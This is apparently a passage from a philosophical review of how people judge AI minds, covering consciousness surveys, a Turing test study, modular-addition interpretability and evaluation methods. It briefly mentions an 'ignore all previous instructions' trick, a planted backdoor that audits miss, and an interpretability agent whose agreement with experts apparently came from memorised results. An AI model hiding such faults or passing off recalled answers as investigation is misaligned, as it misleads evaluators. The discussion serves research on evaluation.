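Beliefs about what goes on inside a system might matter more when people judge whether it has experiences, because a person could find a chatbot's conversation flawless and still deny that it feels anything. Colombatto and colleagues asked participants to rate ChatGPT from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"). They found that 43% chose 1, and they describe the other 57% as attributing some possibility of consciousness to ChatGPT.

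That 57% includes even people who chose 2. The median rating was 6 and the average 21.5, so most people thought consciousness very unlikely, while a minority took it quite seriously. When Colombatto and Fleming asked Americans the same question 13 months earlier, only 33% chose 1. People may have become more sceptical, but two samples can't establish a trend, and opinions may have changed since 2024.

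Participants also rated ChatGPT on 20 mental states. They gave it an average of 59 out of 100 for capacities related to intelligence, such as memory, planning and reasoning, but only 12 for experiences such as fear, pleasure and hope. This fits the 2025 survey in which people thought ChatGPT was no more capable of pleasure and pain than a rock.

Specific questions are probably more informative than a general one about consciousness. Reuter argues in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness* that "consciousness" is not an everyday word. About 13,000 of its 21,011 uses in a large collection of contemporary American English come from academic articles and scientific blogs, and many speakers use it to mean being awake. Some of the people who gave ChatGPT a low but not minimal score may have been unsure what the question meant rather than how to answer it.

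A chatbot's manner also affects how conscious it seems. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which people's judgements of a chatbot's consciousness depended more on whether it reflected on its own thinking and expressed emotion than on how knowledgeable it seemed. According to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, phrases such as "I might be wrong" and references to the speaker's own past make a system seem more conscious.

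People may take these cues as evidence of a process, so although the cues are all outputs, their influence may not support intuitive behaviourism. Someone who says "I might be wrong" seems to be checking her own thoughts, and people may assume that a chatbot that writes it is doing the same. People also disagree about what the cues mean. In the survey, the same cue made some participants more inclined to attribute consciousness and others less. Perhaps some read an expression of emotion as a sign of feeling and others as a sign that someone had trained the system to sound that way.

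Weizenbaum expected people to lose their illusions about a program once somebody explained how it worked. If knowledge generally had this effect, people who knew more about language models should attribute less consciousness to them. However, *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* reports that people who were more familiar with AI systems attributed more consciousness to them. People can become familiar with a chatbot by using it every day without learning how it produces a sentence, though, and those who suspect that it has feelings may spend more time talking to it.

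People who work with such systems professionally are not always sceptical either. In 2022, a Google engineer claimed that the company's conversational system LaMDA was sentient because it seemed able to discuss emotions, morality and self-awareness. Google and the scientific community rejected the claim. The engineer evidently gave more weight to LaMDA's output than to what he knew about how it worked, though his case is little evidence of what others who understand the technology think.

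Experience with a machine can also make people distinguish it more sharply from a human. Jaeger and colleagues found that learning science by teaching a computer character called Betty sharpened middle-school pupils' distinction between human and mechanical behaviour. The character contained only what they had taught it, so they may have learned something about how it worked as well as how it talked.

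Telling people that a system is artificial doesn't seem to be enough to stop them from perceiving a mind in it. *The Embodied Hijack*, a theoretical paper from 2026, cites research in which people continued to perceive one after learning what the system was. To test Weizenbaum's prediction, researchers would need to explain to people how a chatbot produces its replies, and ask them about its experiences before and after. They should give a second group an equally long explanation of something irrelevant, such as how the chatbot's company makes money, in case reading anything technical makes people more sceptical.

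People who believe that a machine can suffer have a reason to think its interests count, but ratings of experience are only indirect evidence of whether people grant it moral standing. The low ratings for fear and pleasure suggest that most participants would not have thought it wrong to switch ChatGPT off for good. However, Colombatto and colleagues were studying trust and did not ask about this. Some participants who gave ChatGPT a small chance of consciousness might think that even a small chance calls for some care.

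### What judges look for in a Turing test

Judges in a Turing test are not told which messages come from a machine and must work it out from the messages themselves. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran a version with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. In each game, a judge exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the human. The analysis covers 1,023 games.

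When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, interrogators chose it over the real person as the human 73% of the time. Without these instructions, they chose GPT-4.5 only 36% of the time. They chose GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model also without the instructions, 21% of the time, and Weizenbaum's ELIZA 23% of the time.

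We can learn very little about the programs from these verdicts. The same model did twice as well when its manner was changed, while a large language model and a few pages of keyword rules did about equally badly. The interrogators were not rating intelligence, and too much ability could reveal that a witness was a machine. Some chose a witness as the human because it had made an error or did not know something they thought any AI should know.

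Interrogators' explanations also concerned manner more than ability. They most often cited a witness's writing style (27%), such as a typing error, and how the conversation flowed (23%), and mentioned knowledge and reasoning much less often. Many could say only that they had a feeling. One wrote that the first witness had "human vibes" and the second "human imitation vibes", but the first was GPT-4.5 and the second was the person. Another rejected the real human as too hostile and picked ELIZA as the human.

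The interrogators were trying to find out what was producing the messages, but they had only the messages to judge by. People who care a great deal about the process would have had to rely on the same clues, and might have interpreted them just as badly. Interrogators who said they knew more about language models were not consistently better at finding the human. The result is therefore weak evidence that people respond to surface performance rather than process.

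They could have asked more revealing questions. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested a witness's knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they said something bizarre to see how the witness would react, or tried a trick such as telling it to ignore all previous instructions. Like the teacher who asks for 13 × 14, they learned more about what was producing the answers when they asked for something it might not be ready for.

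## AI systems that behave alike but work differently inside

Judges in a Turing test see only messages, but researchers who train a neural network can also examine the numbers inside it, and can sometimes tell whether two networks that give the same answers reach them in the same way. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths, or weights, of the connections. Nobody writes down a method for the network to follow, so researchers have to work out afterwards what method it has learned, which they call mechanistic interpretability.

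Modular addition has become a standard test case. It means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, called the modulus. People use a modulus of 12 when they say that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 will end at 1. Researchers can test a network on every possible question because there are so few.

### A network that memorised before it could add

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers modulo 113. The networks trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They soon got every training pair right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, their accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

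Suppose a tester compares a copy of the network from before the improvement with one from after it. Both give the same answers on the 3,800 or so training pairs, but on the other 8,900 the early copy mostly fails and the late copy almost always succeeds. Like the adder and the table that stops at 12 × 12, they agree on some inputs but not all. Bigelow and Ullman mention the debate over whether language models have truly learned to solve tasks or have only stored a large repertoire of responses. If that difference is like the one between the two copies, testers can detect it by asking new questions, without looking inside the models.

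Nanda and colleagues looked inside the trained network and found that it placed the numbers around circles and added them by rotation. When they replaced the network's final scores with a formula based on five such circles, the error on unseen pairs fell, which suggests that the formula left out nothing important.

They also measured how strongly the network relied on this method at each stage of training. The measures improved steadily before accuracy on the unseen pairs jumped. The jump came late, while training was removing the memorised answers. By then the network had already learned the general method, though its answers had hardly shown it. Someone who had looked inside could have predicted the improvement better than someone who saw only the test results. But Nanda and colleagues designed their measures after working out what the trained network did, and an observer who didn't know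 the method in advance would have found it much harder to track.

### Two ways to add around a circle

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a modulus of 59, which gives 3,481 possible pairs. Zhong and colleagues trained two kinds of network that both reached perfect accuracy. One appeared to use the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock, and the other a method they call the Pizza.

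If the numbers from 0 to 58 are spaced evenly around a circle, they are about 6.1° apart. To add 30 and 40, the Clock adds their angles, 183° and 244°, to get 427°. That is one full turn plus 67°, which is the angle for 11, the correct answer because 70 is 59 plus 11.

The Pizza instead finds the point halfway between 30 and 40, which lies inside the circle. This point is on a line through the centre at an angle of 34°, half of 67°. Every pair of numbers whose answer is 11 has its halfway point on this line, and every other answer has its own line. The network finds the answer by identifying the line nearest to the point.

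The Pizza has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. 20 and 50 also add up to 70, but their halfway point is almost at the centre, where all the lines cross. The formulas for the two methods show how much this matters. The network gives each possible answer *c* a score and chooses the answer with the highest one. For inputs *a* and *b*, with *w* = 360°/59, the scores are:

Clock(*c*) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

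Pizza(*c*) = |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

On a circle of radius 1, the extra factor in the Pizza formula is the halfway point's distance from the centre.

| Inputs | Clock's score for 11 | Clock's lead over 10 and 12 | Pizza's score for 11 | Pizza's lead over 10 and 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 40 | 1.00 | 0.0057 | 0.86 | 0.0049 |
| 20 and 50 | 1.00 | 0.0057 | 0.03 | 0.00015 |

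Both methods choose 11 each time, but the Pizza method's lead is about 32 times smaller for 20 and 50, so a little noise could easily produce a wrong answer. The trained networks avoid this by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order, and adding up the scores. On one of the Pizza network's circles, for example, 0 and 1 are 17 places apart, so 20 and 50 are not nearly opposite and their halfway point is 0.44 from the centre.

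When Zhong and colleagues left the Pizza network with only one circle, it answered 32.8% of questions correctly. With three circles, it answered 91.4% correctly, while the Clock network still answered every question correctly. The researchers also measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how independent each network's score for the correct answer was of the gap between the two inputs. The result was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network, as expected from the formulas.

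With all their circles in place, the networks give the same answer to every question anyone could ask them. In that respect they resemble Blockhead and an intelligent speaker, and the early and late copies of Nanda and colleagues' network do not. A table with 3,481 entries would match them too. Someone who agrees with Block would presumably rate the table below both networks, and might regard the Clock and the Pizza as he regards the binary and decimal multipliers, which work differently but equally sensibly. An intuitive behaviourist would rate all three the same. (This assumes that the answer is the only output. The scores differ, so anyone who could see those would be able to tell the networks apart without opening them.)

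### Whether the two methods are really different

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), however, argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of the same algorithm, which finds the answer by combining several clues. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each clue allows several numbers, but only 10 fits both. On this account, each group of units in the network similarly favours a set of candidates that are close together on its circle, and the correct answer is the one that all the groups favour. The researchers compare the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that search a network in the same order but store their lists differently.

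In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released. They looked at the first layer of units after the inputs are combined. In both networks, the activity of these units formed a flat disc, the pattern that the Pizza method should produce. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training.

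This is strong evidence that the two networks have more in common than Zhong and colleagues thought. But the networks still differ greatly in how much their final scores depend on the gap between the inputs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained a network that receives its two inputs side by side instead of added together. Its units formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. They treat the disc as a flattened torus and put both shapes in one family, but someone interested in finer details could count them as different.

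Part of the disagreement is therefore about how closely to compare the mechanisms. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) treats it as established that networks place the numbers on a circle, and examines how training produces this arrangement. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a general rule that two descriptions of an algorithm are equivalent if the ways of implementing them are equivalent. Intuitive cognitivists also have to choose how much detail to consider. Someone who values a general method may rate the Clock and the Pizza equally, whereas someone who values economy may prefer the Clock because it needs fewer circles. Nobody seems to have asked laypeople which they prefer.

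### Differences that appear when a network is damaged

Two networks that give the same output for every input can still behave differently once their weights change by the same amount. For example, a tiny network can multiply its input by 6 using two connections in a row, each of which multiplies by its own weight. The weights could be 2 and 3, or 60 and 0.1. If both weights increase by 0.1, the network with weights of 2 and 3 now multiplies by 6.51, but the other multiplies by about 12.

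*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows mathematically that larger networks of this kind can compute the same function while arranging information inside themselves in almost any way. In one demonstration, a network learned where items belong in a hierarchy. Braun and colleagues chose weights that made its internal representations of the items form the shape of an elephant, and the network still gave the right outputs. If a network is resistant to noise in its weights, its internal arrangement must reflect the task. Good performance on new examples and resistance to noisy inputs don't guarantee this. Simulations suggest that the same holds for more realistic networks.

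An engineer who cares only about results still has a reason to care how a network works inside, because two networks that passed every test could perform very differently after being compressed to run on a cheaper chip. Compression usually changes a network's weights slightly. A behaviourist who counts potential behaviour could agree, if that includes what a machine would do after someone altered it. But the engineer could also check for such a difference by compressing both networks and testing them again.

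### What looking inside can establish

Examining a large network takes many experiments. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the question is how many are needed to support a claim about how a network works. Their answer depends on *D*, the average amount of information that one trial gives for telling the network apart from the most similar one for which the claim is false. If the experimenter accepts a risk α of wrongly asserting the claim, the average number of trials must be at least

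log(1/α) / *D*

For a risk of 5%, log(1/α) is about 3. If *D* is 0.01, the experimenter needs at least 300 trials. If *D* is zero, no number of trials is enough, because the experiment would give the same results whether the claim was true or false.

He and colleagues tested 30 small networks that read a string of zeros and ones and track whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. To find which units store this information, they fed a network two different strings and copied the activity of some units from one run to the other. If the network then carried on as if it had read the other string, those units were enough to carry the information. All 30 networks were perfectly accurate, but the smallest sufficient group had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

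Similar differences appear in the language models that He and colleagues studied. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, relied on three attention heads, which are components that move information between words. Five models with the same design each relied on two. All six were about 99% accurate on the examples tested, but nobody knows whether they agree on every input, since nobody could try every sentence.

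He and colleagues also registered 223 claims about circuits in larger language models, with up to 7.6 billion weights, and established 220 of them. This is impressive, but the claims are narrow. For example, knowing that two attention heads are enough to carry an answer doesn't explain what the heads do with it.

Explanations of what a model's components do are less reliable. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 to investigate circuits for which human researchers had already published explanations. Researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous word, but when Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 varied texts, it gave that word the most attention in only 42% of cases.

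The agent often agreed with the human explanations, but Haklay and colleagues found evidence that it had memorised the published results for at least one task, and it could guess others from superficial clues. Its agreement with the experts was therefore poor evidence that it had investigated well. An evaluator who judges interpretability agents only by their conclusions has the same problem as the teacher who hears a pupil say "56". Haklay and colleagues suggest checking the explanations by testing whether components that supposedly do the same job can replace one another.

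Looking inside a system would be most valuable if it behaved well in tests but contained something that would make it behave badly later. Suppose someone tampers with a network that adds two numbers modulo 113, so that it gives a wrong answer for one secret pair. A tester who tries 1,000 pairs at random has a 92% chance of missing the fault. Trying all 12,769 pairs would find it, but no such complete test exists for a language model. Inspecting the weights might reveal the tampering, but He and colleagues cite work in which audits failed to detect mechanisms that researchers had planted.

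### Behavioural tests and reasoning traces

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should study AI agents through their behaviour. They imagine two negotiators who win the same discount for a client, one by listening and finding shared interests and the other by making threats. Both would get the same score if it were based on the discount. Cherep and colleagues think AI evaluations too often rely only on such scores.

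In robotics, a controller that only ever switches a motor fully on or off can match a smoother controller on standard benchmarks, even though it could damage a real machine. In another case, a simple rhythm generator that ignored its sensors walked about as well as controllers that had learned from experience. When researchers made the sensors noisy, the learned controllers got much worse, but the rhythm generator kept walking.

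Anyone who watches the motor or interferes with the sensors can see these differences. The negotiators also differ in what they say, as well as in whatever they are thinking. So Cherep and colleagues are objecting to narrow tests, and an intuitive behaviourist could fully agree with them. Cherep and colleagues describe their proposal as complementary to interpretability.

In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) want evaluators to assess the reasoning process as well as the final answer. They define reasoning as a search in which each step depends on the result of the previous one, and which stops when the system has found what it was looking for. A correct answer doesn't prove that a model has reasoned in this way. A model that has seen only three maths problems of a certain type may have to reason its way through the fourth. A model that has seen 10,000 may answer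 the next one using familiar patterns, and one that has seen that exact problem may repeat the stored solution.

By "process", Nwadike and colleagues mean the intermediate steps that a model writes down, not its internal workings. They have good reason to focus on these steps. A language model does a fixed amount of computation each time it produces a piece of text, so it cannot carry out an arbitrarily long search without writing anything down. By writing down an intermediate result and reading it again, it can continue for as long as the problem requires. On hard problems, the written steps may therefore be part of the computation.

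Written steps are still output, so an evaluator could follow both papers' advice without examining the model's weights. But the steps may not be faithful, meaning that they may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model works out 12 × 7 + 6 by writing that 12 × 7 is 84 and then answers 90. An evaluator could change the 84 to 74 and let the model continue. If it now answers 80, it was probably using the written step. If it still answers 90, it may have ignored the step or noticed the mistake. The evaluator would have to run more tests or look inside the model to tell which.

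Bonard gives a more principled reason to rely on behaviour. Analysing the algorithm works well for a program as short as ELIZA, but he thinks it fails for modern networks because nobody understands them well enough. People who try it anyway tend to argue from how the network was trained. Some philosophers, for example, say that a language model cannot make genuine assertions because its only goal is to select likely words. Bonard replies that a model might learn to work out what writers mean because that helps it predict their words.

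He also points out that we don't need to understand how other people's brains work to know that they can communicate. This is a strong argument against the view that evaluators must always look inside a system. It is a weaker argument that looking inside is hopeless, since He and colleagues have established precise claims about models with billions of weights. But those claims are about which components carry an answer, which is far from showing that a model intends to communicate.

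### Experts on machine consciousness

People judge whether a chatbot is conscious partly by how it talks. He and colleagues think experts should give this little weight, because a system trained on human writing will reproduce the outward signs of consciousness whether or not it has experiences. They say serious assessments therefore look for the kinds of internal organisation that scientific theories associate with consciousness.

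An assessment of whether a system is conscious is only as good as the theory behind it. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with φ (phi), which roughly measures how far a system works as a whole that cannot be cut into independent parts. Researchers constructed two small networks that respond to inputs in exactly the same way after a set delay. One contains loops, so its units influence one another, and its φ is 0.28 bits. In the other, signals travel in only one direction, and its φ is zero. The researchers also prove that every network with loops has a loop-free counterpart that gives the same responses after a set delay.

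If an experimenter sets the input and reads the output after that delay, *D* is zero, and no number of trials can show which network has loops. Recording one internal unit makes the difference easy to detect. In He and colleagues' calculation, about 17 trials with one unit recorded would give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network, and about four trials would be enough with all four units recorded.

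But finding the loops does not show that a system is conscious. He and colleagues describe their twins as an exact version of the "unfolding argument", which critics have used against theories like this one. If two systems respond identically, no experiment on their responses could confirm that one is conscious and the other is not. A supporter of the theory can say that this is why researchers must look inside, while a critic can say that the theory has made consciousness something no behaviour could provide evidence for. He and colleagues ask only whether anyone could measure φ, and take no position on whether φ is consciousness.

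φ can be difficult to calculate even for a very small network. In one four-unit network, if one unit goes unrecorded, every value of φ from 0 to 1.13 bits fits the data equally well, and the highest possible value for a network of that size is 1.21 bits. Experts are very unlikely to be able to calculate φ for a chatbot in the near future.

Behaviour is probably better evidence of consciousness in animals than in chatbots. An octopus that guards an injured arm did not learn to do so from descriptions of pain. A poor test can still mislead researchers, and Cherep and colleagues quote the ethologist Frans de Waal's warning that different results often come from different methods. For a chatbot, researchers would need to find behaviour that its training text does not explain, which is hard to identify because the text covers so much of human life.

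### From what people care about to what evaluators should do

How people rate machines doesn't show how evaluators should test them, so Bigelow and Ullman's proposal to extend the Turing Test to algorithms also needs a premise about what the test is for.

One could argue that evaluators should report whatever the public cares about. Shops tell customers how hens were kept, even if the eggs taste the same, because many customers want to know. A regulator could require companies to disclose whether a chatbot retrieves its answers or works them out. This view would make Bigelow and Ullman's results directly relevant. But their participants preferred programs that were shorter or more general, and interpretability researchers rarely find differences of that kind. If one model uses two attention heads where another uses three, it would be hard to explain to the public why they differ, and even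 harder to explain why people should care.

Another premise is that a system's internal workings help to predict what it will do. If so, evaluators should examine them even if the whole public is intuitively behaviourist. Bigelow and Ullman observe that interpretability research and alignment research (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) both presuppose that algorithms matter beyond performance. But many researchers in these fields are worried about future performance, which gives them a reason to study algorithms whatever laypeople think.

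How useful it is to look inside a system depends on how fully its outputs can be checked. Someone who only wants correct answers from a network that adds modulo 59 can check all 3,481 pairs, so it doesn't matter to them whether the network uses the Clock, the Pizza or a table. A language model's outputs can't all be checked, so even an imperfect look inside may add useful information. The best evidence for this in the cases above is Nanda and colleagues' network, which had learned to add before its answers showed it.

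A third premise is that the property in question is internal. Block thinks this about intelligence, and supporters of integrated information theory think it about consciousness. If they are right, neither tests of behaviour alone nor surveys of the public could ever show whether a system has the property.

Someone who accepts one of these premises still has to decide how to use limited time. A company about to release a language model might have time for either 10,000 more test questions or a month of research on the model's circuits. The right choice depends on which is more likely to reveal a dangerous fault, and people's preferences between maze robots don't help answer that question.
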